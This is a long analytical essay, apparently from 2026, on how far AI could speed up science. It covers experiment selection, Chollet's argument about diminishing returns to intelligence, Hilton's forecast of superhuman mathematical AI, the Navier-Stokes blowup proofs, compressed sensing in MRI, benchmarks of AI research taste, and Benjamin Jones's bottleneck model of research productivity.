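The most direct way to reduce the backlog of untested ideas is to choose better experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual scientist could match. Reis-Filho and Chang similarly want AI to pick the experiment that best distinguishes between rival explanations, even if another experiment would be more likely to confirm the favoured explanation.

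Better planning of experiments could save a lot of time. Suppose a biologist has eight explanations for a disease, exactly one of which is right. Testing them one at a time could take seven experiments, or three and a half years if each lasts six months. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, three would be enough, and the answer would come after a year and a half. Even a perfect planner couldn't count on needing fewer, because a yes-or-no result can't reliably rule out more than half the list. In practice the biologist would probably need more, because biological results are noisy and an experiment that divides the list so neatly may not exist.

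Running experiments in parallel is a better answer to the argument about time. The biologist could run all seven tests at once and have the answer in six months. But that takes more than twice as many experiments as the careful plan, which lengthens the queue for laboratory space. Parallel work therefore helps most when experiments are slow, use few resources and don't depend on one another.

New instruments are the main way to get missing observations. McCarty describes Live-seq, a method that takes a tiny sample from inside a living cell and reads which genes are active without killing it. Better methods would also save some time. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from a Georgia salt marsh, doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* takes. McCarty estimates that faster-growing bacteria, or a way of copying genes without cells, could save a day or two per experiment. Cheaper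 materials would let laboratories test more ideas. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. Researchers have to develop these tools at the bench, so this approach will probably take the longest to have an effect.

These replies don't address how to get permits approved or factories built. Amodei hopes AI could help improve the clinical trial system. Teslo agrees that it can help with paperwork and with matching patients to trials, but doubts that this would shorten trials much without deep regulatory reform. Barnett and colleagues propose using AI workers throughout the economy, including in construction and engineering. They founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI programmers, so they have a commercial interest in this proposal. It would also require AI that can do far more than solve mathematics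 and software.

### Does intelligence have diminishing returns?

A more radical objection is that even the thinking can't get much better. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, makes this argument in posts from March 2026 quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio, which Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* as a system's efficiency at turning experience into general models of the world. Such a ratio has a best possible value. Chollet compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He thinks smart people are not quite at the limit, but that further gains will soon be marginal.

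If laboratories are the bottleneck, building more of them would make extra intelligence useful again. If Chollet is right, this would help little, because a more intelligent scientist would learn little more than a good human scientist from the same results. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model that treats AI's productivity at its tasks and the strength of bottlenecks as separate quantities.

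Chollet (2012) had earlier made a different claim in *The Singularity is not coming*, that discoveries get harder to make as a field uses up the easy ones. In his simulation, a field has 100 possible discoveries, each assigned a random importance and a random amount of required effort. Researchers arrive one after another with equal effort to spend, and each takes the best discoveries left. On average, the first scores 801 points for importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet did not base the random values on data, but MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for the same tendency in their formula. This tendency would slow human and artificial researchers alike.

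The 2026 claim is most convincing where the available facts are of little use in predicting the outcome. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because chance plays too large a part. The claim is less convincing for problems with many interacting parts. Chollet says people can make up for their limited memory with external tools, but Towell replies that a person can write 500 variables in a notebook and still consider only about seven together. Towell's example is predicting protein structure, a problem that people with computers failed to solve for decades before AlphaFold. Smith suggests that other parts of nature may follow patterns too complicated for people to grasp but regular enough for AI to use.

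Chollet also excludes speed and memory from his definition of intelligence, and agrees that machines will have more of both. Smith adds that people can copy AI systems far more easily than they can train human experts. All three advantages make cognitive labour cheaper and more plentiful. If Chollet is right, there is a limit to how much one scientist can learn from a given set of facts, but a million tireless artificial scientists could still do a great deal of research without being much more intelligent than the best human ones.

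## What theorems and programs would do on their own

The optimists and sceptics above mostly argue about AI that can do all of a scientist's thinking. A narrower case is AI that can prove nearly any theorem and write nearly any program, but does the rest of research no better than before. Jacob Hilton, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety at the research organisation ARC, thought the world might be in roughly this position for several years around 2030 (*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, 2025).

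Hilton would consider mathematics solved once AI could return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem that a human mathematician could have settled informally in about ten years. He thought AI could plausibly meet that standard in four to eight years, between 2029 and 2033. He expected slower progress wherever results are hard to check or take months to arrive, and doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033.

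He wrote that such a machine would completely upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics. Outside these formal sciences, he expected the largest effects in cryptography, formal verification and programming languages, followed by areas such as experimental physics and computational chemistry. Formal results aren't the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences, so any speed-up there would depend more on coding, robotics and tasks with no clear right answer.

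Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification in every case. It has been rare because it takes so much work. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, finished in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) drew attention to the computer-checkable proof that accompanied one of the year's famous results, while most coverage focused on the result itself. If proofs took little work, verification could become routine for pacemakers and power grids. But a proof that an insulin pump's software follows its dosing rule can't show that the rule suits the patient.

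### How 2026 compared

About a year after his forecast, Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. The hardest results of 2026 do seem to have come years earlier than the range he predicted. It is less clear that AI had met his standard, which requires reliability. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given in October, although nobody knows how many of the rest a person could have solved in ten years. Hilton had also deliberately ignored the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. By September, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, which may explain some of the extra pace.

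His ranking of fields has held up well so far. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes both fascination and unease among mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. Organisers were asking colleagues how one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science should change. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Theorems did not bring comparable change to any experimental science that year.

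### Could calculation replace prototypes?

One reader of Hilton's forecast replied that it considered only what people already use proofs for, and that they would find new uses if proofs became nearly free. Some industries might already be able to state their design problems in full, yet build and test prototypes because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. If a prototype takes six months and $50,000, a company with a machine that settles the same question by calculation could try dozens of designs a day for perhaps $1,000. The reader couldn't name such an industry but thought there was a decent chance that some exist.

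Another reader replied by rewriting that sentence to be about protein structure prediction and newly designed proteins. The implication seems to be that people could have made the same promise about proteins, where AI largely solved the prediction problem but everything else did not speed up to match. The comparison is a fair warning, because a company can state precisely the problem of what shape a protein chain will fold into, but whether the protein will help a patient depends on facts outside the calculation.

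Still, the rejoinder doesn't apply to cases where the calculation covers everything that matters. Chip design comes close, because engineers build circuits to follow exact logical rules. After a fault in the division circuit of its Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company came to rely much more on formal proofs for its arithmetic circuits. Nobody has written down the rules for cells or soils as completely, so the new uses for easily produced proofs will probably be mostly in things people have designed.

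A different reply is harder to reconcile with Hilton's view. AI that is superhuman at anything easy to check could do much of the engineering in AI research, and one commenter guessed that automating all of that engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast. Mathematics and software could then affect biology indirectly, by helping to produce AI that is good at biology. If so, the period in which AI has mastered only proofs and programs might be short.

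### Exact equations and real air

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to calculate the air around a wing, the weather and the movement of blood through medical devices. For a fluid that doesn't compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The equations apply Newton's second law to a small parcel of fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

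On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of blowup for a fluid under a smooth outside force. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once. They had a solution after 88 hours and spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean and checking it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof of blowup without an outside force, produced with heavy use of AI. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to construct a flow that approximately repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

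A simplified version shows how speed can become infinite in a finite time. Suppose the pattern keeps repeating, each time at half the size. The equations then require the speed to double at each stage and each stage to last a quarter as long as the one before. If the first stage lasts one second, the infinitely many stages last a total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or four-thirds of a second, and by then the speed has grown without limit.

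Real air would stop obeying these equations long before that. A flow starting at one metre per second would pass the speed of sound at the ninth doubling, and air compresses at that speed, but the equations treat it as incompressible. In *Headlines and inside stories*, the climate modeller Tapio Schneider (2026) makes the general point that compressibility and the behaviour of molecules take over at very small scales. He adds that turbulence is different from blowup, because viscosity turns the energy of its swirls into heat at a small but finite size. The September proof therefore has little bearing on the turbulence that matters for aircraft and clouds. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that neither answer would radically change how people model weather or climate.

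The wide range of swirl sizes in a turbulent flow limits simulation. The number of grid points needed to capture every swirl grows roughly as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity. At a Reynolds number of ten million, realistic for an aircraft wing, a simulation needs about six million billion points, and the computer must update all of them at each of many tiny time steps. Engineers and forecasters therefore simulate the large swirls and approximate the small ones. Solved mathematics might yield better approximations, and solved software would certainly make them easier to code, but a proof of blowup would not help with either task.

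The engineers Kovac interviewed in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* mostly agreed. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, summed up the effect on engineering as "not much". But a new airliner can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and he says roughly half of both goes on physical prototypes because the simulation software is so poor. Beroz has a commercial interest in better software. If he is right, perfect simulation could at most halve the development time, and only if regulators accepted it in place of every test.

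### From a theorem to a scanner

Compressed sensing is a much more favourable example, because a theorem helped to shorten hospital scans. An MRI scanner records an image's frequencies one set after another, so a scan that needs more measurements takes longer. The traditional rule was to take about as many measurements as the image has pixels. But most images can be compressed, as photograph files are, because only a small share of the numbers describing them matter if they are described in the right way.

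In 2004 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Tao worked out when a scanner could exploit this from the start. David Donoho reached closely related results independently, and both sets of papers appeared in 2006. Suppose an image has n pixels but needs only k significant numbers to describe it. If someone takes

m ≥ C × k × log n

measurements at random, where C is a constant, then with very high probability a computer can recover the image exactly. Among all the images that fit the measurements, it picks the one whose describing numbers have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. An image with a million pixels and 10,000 significant numbers needs about 140,000 measurements times the constant, so the saving can be severalfold.

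Michael Lustig, Donoho and John Pauly showed in 2007 how to apply this to MRI. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first commercial versions in early 2017, one from Siemens for films of the beating heart and one from GE for three-dimensional images. Donoho later said they made scans eight to sixteen times faster. A heart film that had taken several minutes, with the patient repeatedly holding their breath, now took less than half a minute.

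Roughly a decade passed between the published theorems and the MRI scanners that used them. Truly random measurements are impractical because the scanner's magnetic fields have to move smoothly from one frequency to the next, so researchers designed patterns that were random enough for the method to work. The early reconstruction software was too slow for a busy hospital, and programmers had to rewrite it for faster processors. Engineers combined the method with existing scanners that receive signals through several coils at once. Radiologists then had to compare the new images with conventional ones in real patients, including children, before manufacturers could turn the method into a product and seek clearance.

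AI that had mastered mathematics and code could have done much of the design and programming in months, but it could have done little to speed up the patient comparisons or the product cycle. A fair guess is that it would have saved a few years out of the ten. The theorems also did less to start the work than the dates suggest, because geophysicists had used the same kind of minimisation on seismic data since the 1970s without a full explanation of why it worked. The theorems supplied that explanation and showed engineers how few measurements they needed, which presumably made the investment easier to justify.

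Compressed sensing is close to a best case, because hospitals already had the scanners and lacked only a calculation. Most theorems can't be applied to a machine that already exists.

### Code as a share of the work

Far more laboratories use software than theorems. Jo Hannay and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists for *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (2009), and respondents reported spending about 30% of their working time developing software. An online survey on this subject probably attracted people who program more than most, and a bench biologist may write almost no code. By Blekhman's formula for a project in which only one part gets faster, free and instant code would make a scientist at the 30% average about 1.4 times as productive. Someone who spends 80% of the week programming could become five times as productive, while someone who spends 5% would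 become only about 5% more productive.

The measured gains are so far within that range. Researchers in Gamble's survey reported saving seven hours a week, roughly a sixth of a normal working week, on reading and writing as well as code. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Noah Smith collects accounts from a climate scientist, economists and political scientists who say AI agents have sped up their work. The accounts are persuasive that agents help with drafting, data analysis and catching errors. Smith notes that publications are "way up" but that much of the extra output looks poor, and he concludes that it isn't yet clear whether AI is supercharging science.

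These figures leave out programs that nobody would have written before, because the formula assumes that scientists go on doing the same projects. A field station that could never afford a programmer can now have software to count insects in photographs, and an ecologist can rerun an old analysis in fifty ways. The gain from such programs could be larger than the hours saved, but nobody seems to have measured it well.

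### Do the skills carry over?

Even if the theorems were useless, learning to prove them might make AI better at other kinds of thinking. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary what a model learns and then test it on something else. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained small language models with and without code. Adding code improved the models' reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8.2% in relative terms, and their knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%.

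In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics didn't carry the gains over to other subjects. The training method made a large difference. When the researchers trained one model only on mathematics, it got better at other subjects if it learned by trial and error with a reward for correct answers, but often got worse at them if it learned by imitating worked solutions. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and neither tested anything like planning an experiment.

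A more recent physics test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), contains 50 unpublished research calculations on topics from black holes to biological physics. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. It still solved 46 without access to the web, so it had apparently memorised much of the literature. The problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Much of physicists' work is working back from data to a law, but this problem also relied on some wordplay, and one failure is weak evidence of a general weakness.

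Chandra and colleagues also asked why agents that calculate so well had made no notable breakthrough in physics on their own. A physicist needs a theory, an interesting question about it, and a way to turn that question into a calculation, and only the last step resembles their test. In their experience, agents are bad at noticing that a problem is too hard and switching to an easier one that is equally interesting. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. The candidate theory of quantum gravity that appeared the following month fits this account, since it came from a physicist who had worked with GPT-6 Astra for months.

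When agents have to do the whole project, they fail much more often. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 56 tasks that physicists had built from their own research. An agent had to read the literature, choose a method, produce results and write a paper, and it passed only if the results were correct and the paper met every essential requirement. No model, including GPT-6 Astra, passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. Loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition were bigger weaknesses than gaps in knowledge. Still, passing even a quarter of the attempts is remarkable, because the original projects had taken an average of about 270 days.

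Judging which research is worth doing looks harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human judge and 50% for a coin toss. A rerun in November found no improvement, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by five points, so the exact ranking means little. It is more informative that scores showed no clear gain while mathematical ability rose sharply.

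Two other studies also suggest that models are poor at picking promising experiments. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments in language research and ranked them before another program tried them all. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but the study found no evidence that a model's top choice was better than the first experiment it wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals furthest below the papers on chances of success. All three studies concern AI research, which models have read an enormous amount about, so there is little reason to expect them to judge mouse experiments better.

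### Is it a matter of checking?

Models are better at calculation than at judgement, mostly because calculations provide many easy checks that help in training. The quality of a proposal becomes clear only after a year's work, if ever, and experts disagree about it in the meantime. A commenter on Hilton's forecast added that a failed proof does no harm and is easy to retry, which is true of few things outside mathematics.

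FrontierPhysics complicates this, because a program could check the numerical results of its tasks, and agents still failed most of them. But the agents didn't have that program while they worked. They repeatedly had to judge whether a method was sound, and one bad decision could ruin the result. Each task also took a physicist considerable effort to prepare, so nobody has millions of them to train on. Success seems to depend on having many tasks that are easy to check, and on being able to check each step as well as the final result.

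Some predictions are easy to check only because people already collect the measurements needed. Schneider points out that forecasters can trust an AI weather model without understanding it, since they can compare its forecasts with the weather every day. AlphaFold's developers could likewise test its predictions against protein structures already determined in laboratories. No such measurements exist for a projection of rainfall in 2070, and a city has to build its storm drains before anyone can check it. Schneider argues that people can trust such a projection only if they can inspect each step from assumptions to result, which limits how far a black box can replace a conventional model.

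The astrophysicist Adam Frank argues that AI's success in mathematics doesn't imply similar success in the rest of science. He wrote *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) in October in response to claims that AI would soon "solve physics" and cure cancer. He compares mathematics to chess, since both take place entirely within formal rules. The other sciences begin with experiments on a messy world, and nobody can derive mountains, living things or societies from a set of axioms. He says AI can help design an experiment but can't anticipate what a new one will reveal.

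Frank is right that proofs can't replace observations, and this is a strong reason not to expect cures from theorems. It is a weaker argument about what AI can contribute, because people can't predict the results of new experiments either. As Frank says, Einstein needed earlier physicists' measurements, but he also needed to think about them. The physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra solved are part of how physicists make sense of data, unlike chess moves.

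## A model of how far bottlenecks hold back progress

Blekhman's formula shows how much time a project saves when the thinking involved gets faster. It leaves out money, but a laboratory that spends less on thinking can spend more on experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones accounts for this in his model of AI in research, which he offers as a way to quantify Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence" in any field, from software design to cancer drugs.

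In the model, research is a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Machines include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The effect of AI on a field depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), represents this strength.

### Three ways to take an average

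Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and a laboratory completes one unit of each per month. AI then raises the output of the first task to 100 and leaves the second at 1. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean of 100 and 1 is 50.5, which is the right average if one task can replace the other, as when two people pick apples into the same basket. The geometric mean, which is the square root of 100 × 1, is 10. The harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/100 and 1/1, is 1.98. If the first task's output became infinite, the arithmetic and geometric means would too, but the harmonic mean would rise only to 2.

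One formula, the generalised mean, covers all of these:

mean = ((a^θ + b^θ) / 2)^(1/θ)

Setting θ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean. When θ is a very large negative number, the result is practically the smaller of the two outputs, so a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. Jones applies the formula to all the tasks in a field and assumes that θ is below zero:

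rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, ζ is a constant, and Z is the current level of whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises.

In an April 2026 talk, transcribed on the San Francisco Fed's page *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones explained why θ is probably low. A rocket with no engine doesn't fly, however good its other parts are. In a mathematics exam the marks add up, so 98% is an excellent score, but a fault in 2% of a rocket can destroy all of it.

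### What infinitely good machines would add

Jones's main example sets θ at −1 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, roughly the share in statistics for the United States and other rich countries. The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks as well as it can. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at every task they already do, while people do the rest as before.

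The gain comes in two steps. When θ is −1, a laboratory that allocates its budget well spends on each task in proportion to how much that task slows research. A third of the budget goes to machines, so machine tasks account for a third of the delay. Removing them leaves two-thirds of the delay, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the machine budget on people, who then get 1.5 times as much done. Together these steps multiply progress by 1.5 × 1.5, or (2/3)^−2, which is 2.25.

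A finite increase in productivity would bring most of this gain. By the same formula, machines 100 times as productive as today's would multiply progress by 2.04.

Even 2.25 is probably too high for AI, because AI is only one kind of machine. Much non-labour spending goes on buildings, electricity, materials and instruments. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, only a sixth of the hold-up disappears, and progress speeds up by a factor of (5/6)^−2, or 1.44.

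A 44% speed-up would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones notes that productivity growth of 1.8% a year transformed living standards after the Industrial Revolution. If growth were 44% faster, or about 2.6% a year, people would be roughly 50 times as well off in 150 years as they are today, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%.

### Taking over the researchers' tasks

Much larger gains become possible when AI also takes over tasks that researchers do now. Let h be the share of today's human tasks that people keep. If machines are infinitely good at everything else, the most that progress can speed up is

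(2/3 × h)^(−2)

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, h is 0.75 and the ceiling on the speed-up is 4 times. If it takes over 90%, h is 0.1 and the ceiling is 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires h to fall to about 0.47, which means AI must take over roughly 53% of what researchers do. It can't be reached with a smaller share, however capable the AI is. As the share rises further, the productivity required of the machines falls quickly, from about 100 times that of today's machines at 60% to only about 10 times at 80%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

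The figure of 225 assumes that every machine becomes infinitely productive, including the microscopes and the building. Jones warns that such large multiples are harder to reach if many machine tasks don't involve AI, but he doesn't work out by how much. Under his formula, if half of the machine tasks stay unchanged, the ceiling at 90% falls from 225 to about 18. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over 78% of human tasks, and replacing every researcher would speed up progress at most 36 times. These lower figures are probably more realistic for a wet lab.

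At the other extreme, nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics are thinking, so h can fall close to zero and the ceiling almost disappears, which fits what happened in 2026. A large share of the work in drug development is experiments, and Jones expects only a modest speed-up there even with superintelligence.

The size of the speed-up depends on which tasks count as thinking. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and classifies only 6 as needing nothing beyond abstract reasoning, such as writing articles and grant applications. If all 14 tasks matter equally, the formula gives a ceiling of about 7 times, or about 3 if half of the machine tasks stay as they are. But the 8 tasks that Epoch AI excluded include planning studies and investigating the causes of disease, which involve a lot of thinking.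 Only about 4 are plainly hands-on, such as preparing tissue samples. If AI could do the other 10, the ceilings would rise to about 28 and 8. The ceiling for this one occupation therefore ranges from about 3 to about 28, depending on two judgements that reasonable people could make differently.

### How good is the evidence for θ?

The direct evidence for θ comes from people, not machines. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones used differences in results between the people who produced them to estimate θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. Jones argues that the same principles apply when machines vary. They may, but a weak colleague who lowers the quality of a paper is a different kind of bottleneck from a cell culture that takes a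 month to grow, and there's no particular reason for the two to be equally strong.

Jones also points to research tasks at which machines passed people long ago. Doing the matrix calculation for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. If θ were zero or higher, a gain of that size in such a central task should have made economics advance enormously faster, and it doesn't seem to have. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, yet astronomers still can't explain dark matter and doctors can't cure many diseases. Epoch AI makes a similar point about software libraries and labour-saving laboratory equipment, which automated large parts of research but brought only marginal gains.

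These examples are persuasive about the direction but give little evidence of the exact number. Jones concedes that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics. Problems may also have become harder over the same decades. If so, computers could have sped up research a great deal while only keeping progress steady, and θ would be closer to zero than the examples suggest.

Experiments could settle some of this. Jones suggests building on PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, with the work split into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best system in the original study scored 21%. Researchers could vary how well particular parts are done and measure the effect on the final result. Doing this for a drug programme would take far longer, because each result would depend on physical experiments.

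### Dollars and years

Under Amdahl's law, the rule behind Blekhman's formula, the speed of a whole process is also a harmonic mean, taken over the speeds of its steps and weighted by each step's share of the work. So θ is exactly −1 for steps that follow one another. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to office work, where the largest possible gain depends on the share of the work that humans must do. Published estimates of that share come from studies of how people spend their time now, and the minimum share the work requires may be very different.

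Suppose a ten-year project consists of one year of thinking and nine years of experiments and trials. If the thinking becomes instant, the project takes nine years, so it goes about 1.11 times as fast.

Jones's model gives a different result because it measures progress per dollar. If the thinking took a tenth of the project's budget as well as a tenth of its time, making it free would multiply progress per dollar by (0.9)^−2, or about 1.23. If it took half the budget because scientists are expensive, progress per dollar would quadruple. The laboratory could then spend all its money on experiments and run many more of them, but each project would still take nine years.

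This also explains why Jones's ceiling for 90% automation is 225, while Amdahl's law gives 10. In the model, existing machine tasks also become infinitely fast, which raises the ceiling from 10 to 15. The other factor of 15 comes from the budget, because the remaining human tasks used to get a fifteenth of it and now get all of it. Extra money can put more patients into a trial, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up. The 15 is therefore more relevant than the 225 to someone waiting for a particular cure, and even the 15 assumes that none of the waiting is biological.

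### Averaging a second time

Each line of research improves one thing, such as solar cells or a cancer drug, and the economy then combines these improvements. Jones argues that this step has bottlenecks too. Suppose half of the economy becomes ten times as productive and the other half doesn't change. If the halves combine by a harmonic mean, the whole becomes only about 1.8 times as productive.

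Economists call part of this effect Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on things that have hardly improved. In his talk for the San Francisco Fed, Jones compares computers with restaurants. Computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago, yet productivity across the economy has only about tripled. Restaurants still need cooks and waiters, and people spend more on eating out than on computers.

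*Past Automation and Future A.I*, a 2026 paper by Charles Jones (another economist) and Tonetti, finds the same pattern in American income data. The share of income going to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously.

The second average conflicts with MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that very fast progress in a few fields could make up for slow progress in medicine. That depends on what people want from progress. Even spectacular advances in simulation would matter little to someone with dementia. The same problem arises within health, because a person who survives cancer can still die of heart disease. Extending life greatly would require progress against many diseases at once.

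The effect matters less for a single goal. If researchers find a cure for malaria, slow progress in housing won't stop it from working, though it may leave some patients too poor to benefit.

### What the model holds fixed

The model treats the research budget as fixed. If AI makes research a better investment and governments or companies respond by spending more, progress could speed up by more than Jones's multiples. This is quite likely in profitable fields. In the model, doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress, but in practice it probably wouldn't quite do so, because researchers duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers grow.

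The model also holds wages and prices fixed, which Jones defends on the grounds that research is only about 3% of the economy. This assumption works well for one laboratory, which can hire another technician without affecting anyone's pay. But if every biology laboratory saves money on analysis and tries to hire technicians at once, technicians' wages will rise and the savings will buy less bench work. Much of the gain in the model comes from spending those savings, so the multiples are probably too high for a whole field in the first few years, until more people have trained and suppliers have expanded.

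The assumption that the list of tasks is fixed is harder to defend. Researchers sometimes find a method that makes a slow task unnecessary, and Amodei expects this to be one of AI's main contributions. Jones and Tonetti, who make a similar assumption, treat such changes as new ways of doing an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, but they went from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs to tractors with satellite guidance. This approach works less well for research, where a new instrument can change what scientists are trying to find out. New tools can also add work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, whose comments Jones cites, observes that people still do a large share of the important tasks in particle physics despite vast gains in computing.

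Finally, θ itself may change as AI improves. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* shows how this could happen. It replies to an article in which Matthew Barnett estimated how much the economy would grow if AI could do all remote work. Economists usually describe bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Barnett estimated that a thousandfold increase in remote workers would multiply output by about 300 if the elasticity were 10, but by only 1.5 to 3 if it were 0.5.

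The reply imagines an economy of accounting and bricklaying firms, which all need some remote work and some on-site work. At first, customers can easily switch from bricklaying to accounting when remote work gets cheaper, so the elasticity for the whole economy is about 10. As remote work becomes almost free, both kinds of firm spend nearly all their money on on-site work. In one version, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level, even though the elasticity at the start was above 10. An elasticity measured from small changes can therefore badly understate the bottlenecks that appear after a huge change.

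However, bottlenecks may weaken over time. Jones and Tonetti point out that capital can replace labour more easily once firms can move tasks from people to machines. A laboratory with a decade to reorganise has more ways round a bottleneck than one with a month. The best value of θ for next year may therefore be too pessimistic for 2040.

All of Jones's multiples also describe the initial rate of progress. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, some of the speed-up wears off. The evidence he cites suggests ideas do get harder to find, both in the economy as a whole and in computer chips.

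### Where other estimates disagree

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, based on many studies of how easily machines replace workers. This means a θ of about −2.3 and stronger bottlenecks than Jones assumes. The table below shows the results of Jones's formula with their value and with θ = −1/2, a case of weaker bottlenecks that he also considers. Except in the last column, the figures are upper limits that assume infinitely good machines.

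| θ | AI takes over no human tasks | AI takes over 25% | AI takes over 90% | Share AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 3,375 times | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 225 times | 53% |
| −2.3 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 48 times | 70% |

The maximum speed-up when AI does 90% of the work varies about seventyfold across the table, but the share of the work AI must do for a tenfold speed-up varies only from 30% to 70%. Jones's claim that AI must take over a large part of the work is therefore much more secure than any particular estimate of the speed-up.

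Jones and Tonetti calculate that making software infinitely productive would raise American output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with their preferred 0.3, because software is only about 2% of the economy. They estimate that all work done at a computer makes up a third of the economy. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would multiply output by 1.5, less than Jones's 2.25 for a third of research spending. Jones's figure is higher because his laboratory moves the money it saves to its other work, whereas Jones and Tonetti leave the rest of the economy unchanged.

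Those results describe a single jump, but Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when machines keep taking over tasks, including tasks in research. In the first simulation, machines across American business keep improving at their historical pace, and economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then passes 6% around 2030, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Infinite income means the model no longer describes anything real, but the contrast shows how much growth depends on how fast machines take over new tasks.

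The history in the same paper supports this. If American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines it already used, it would have lost about 87% of its later productivity growth. The figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated each task. The two economists call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

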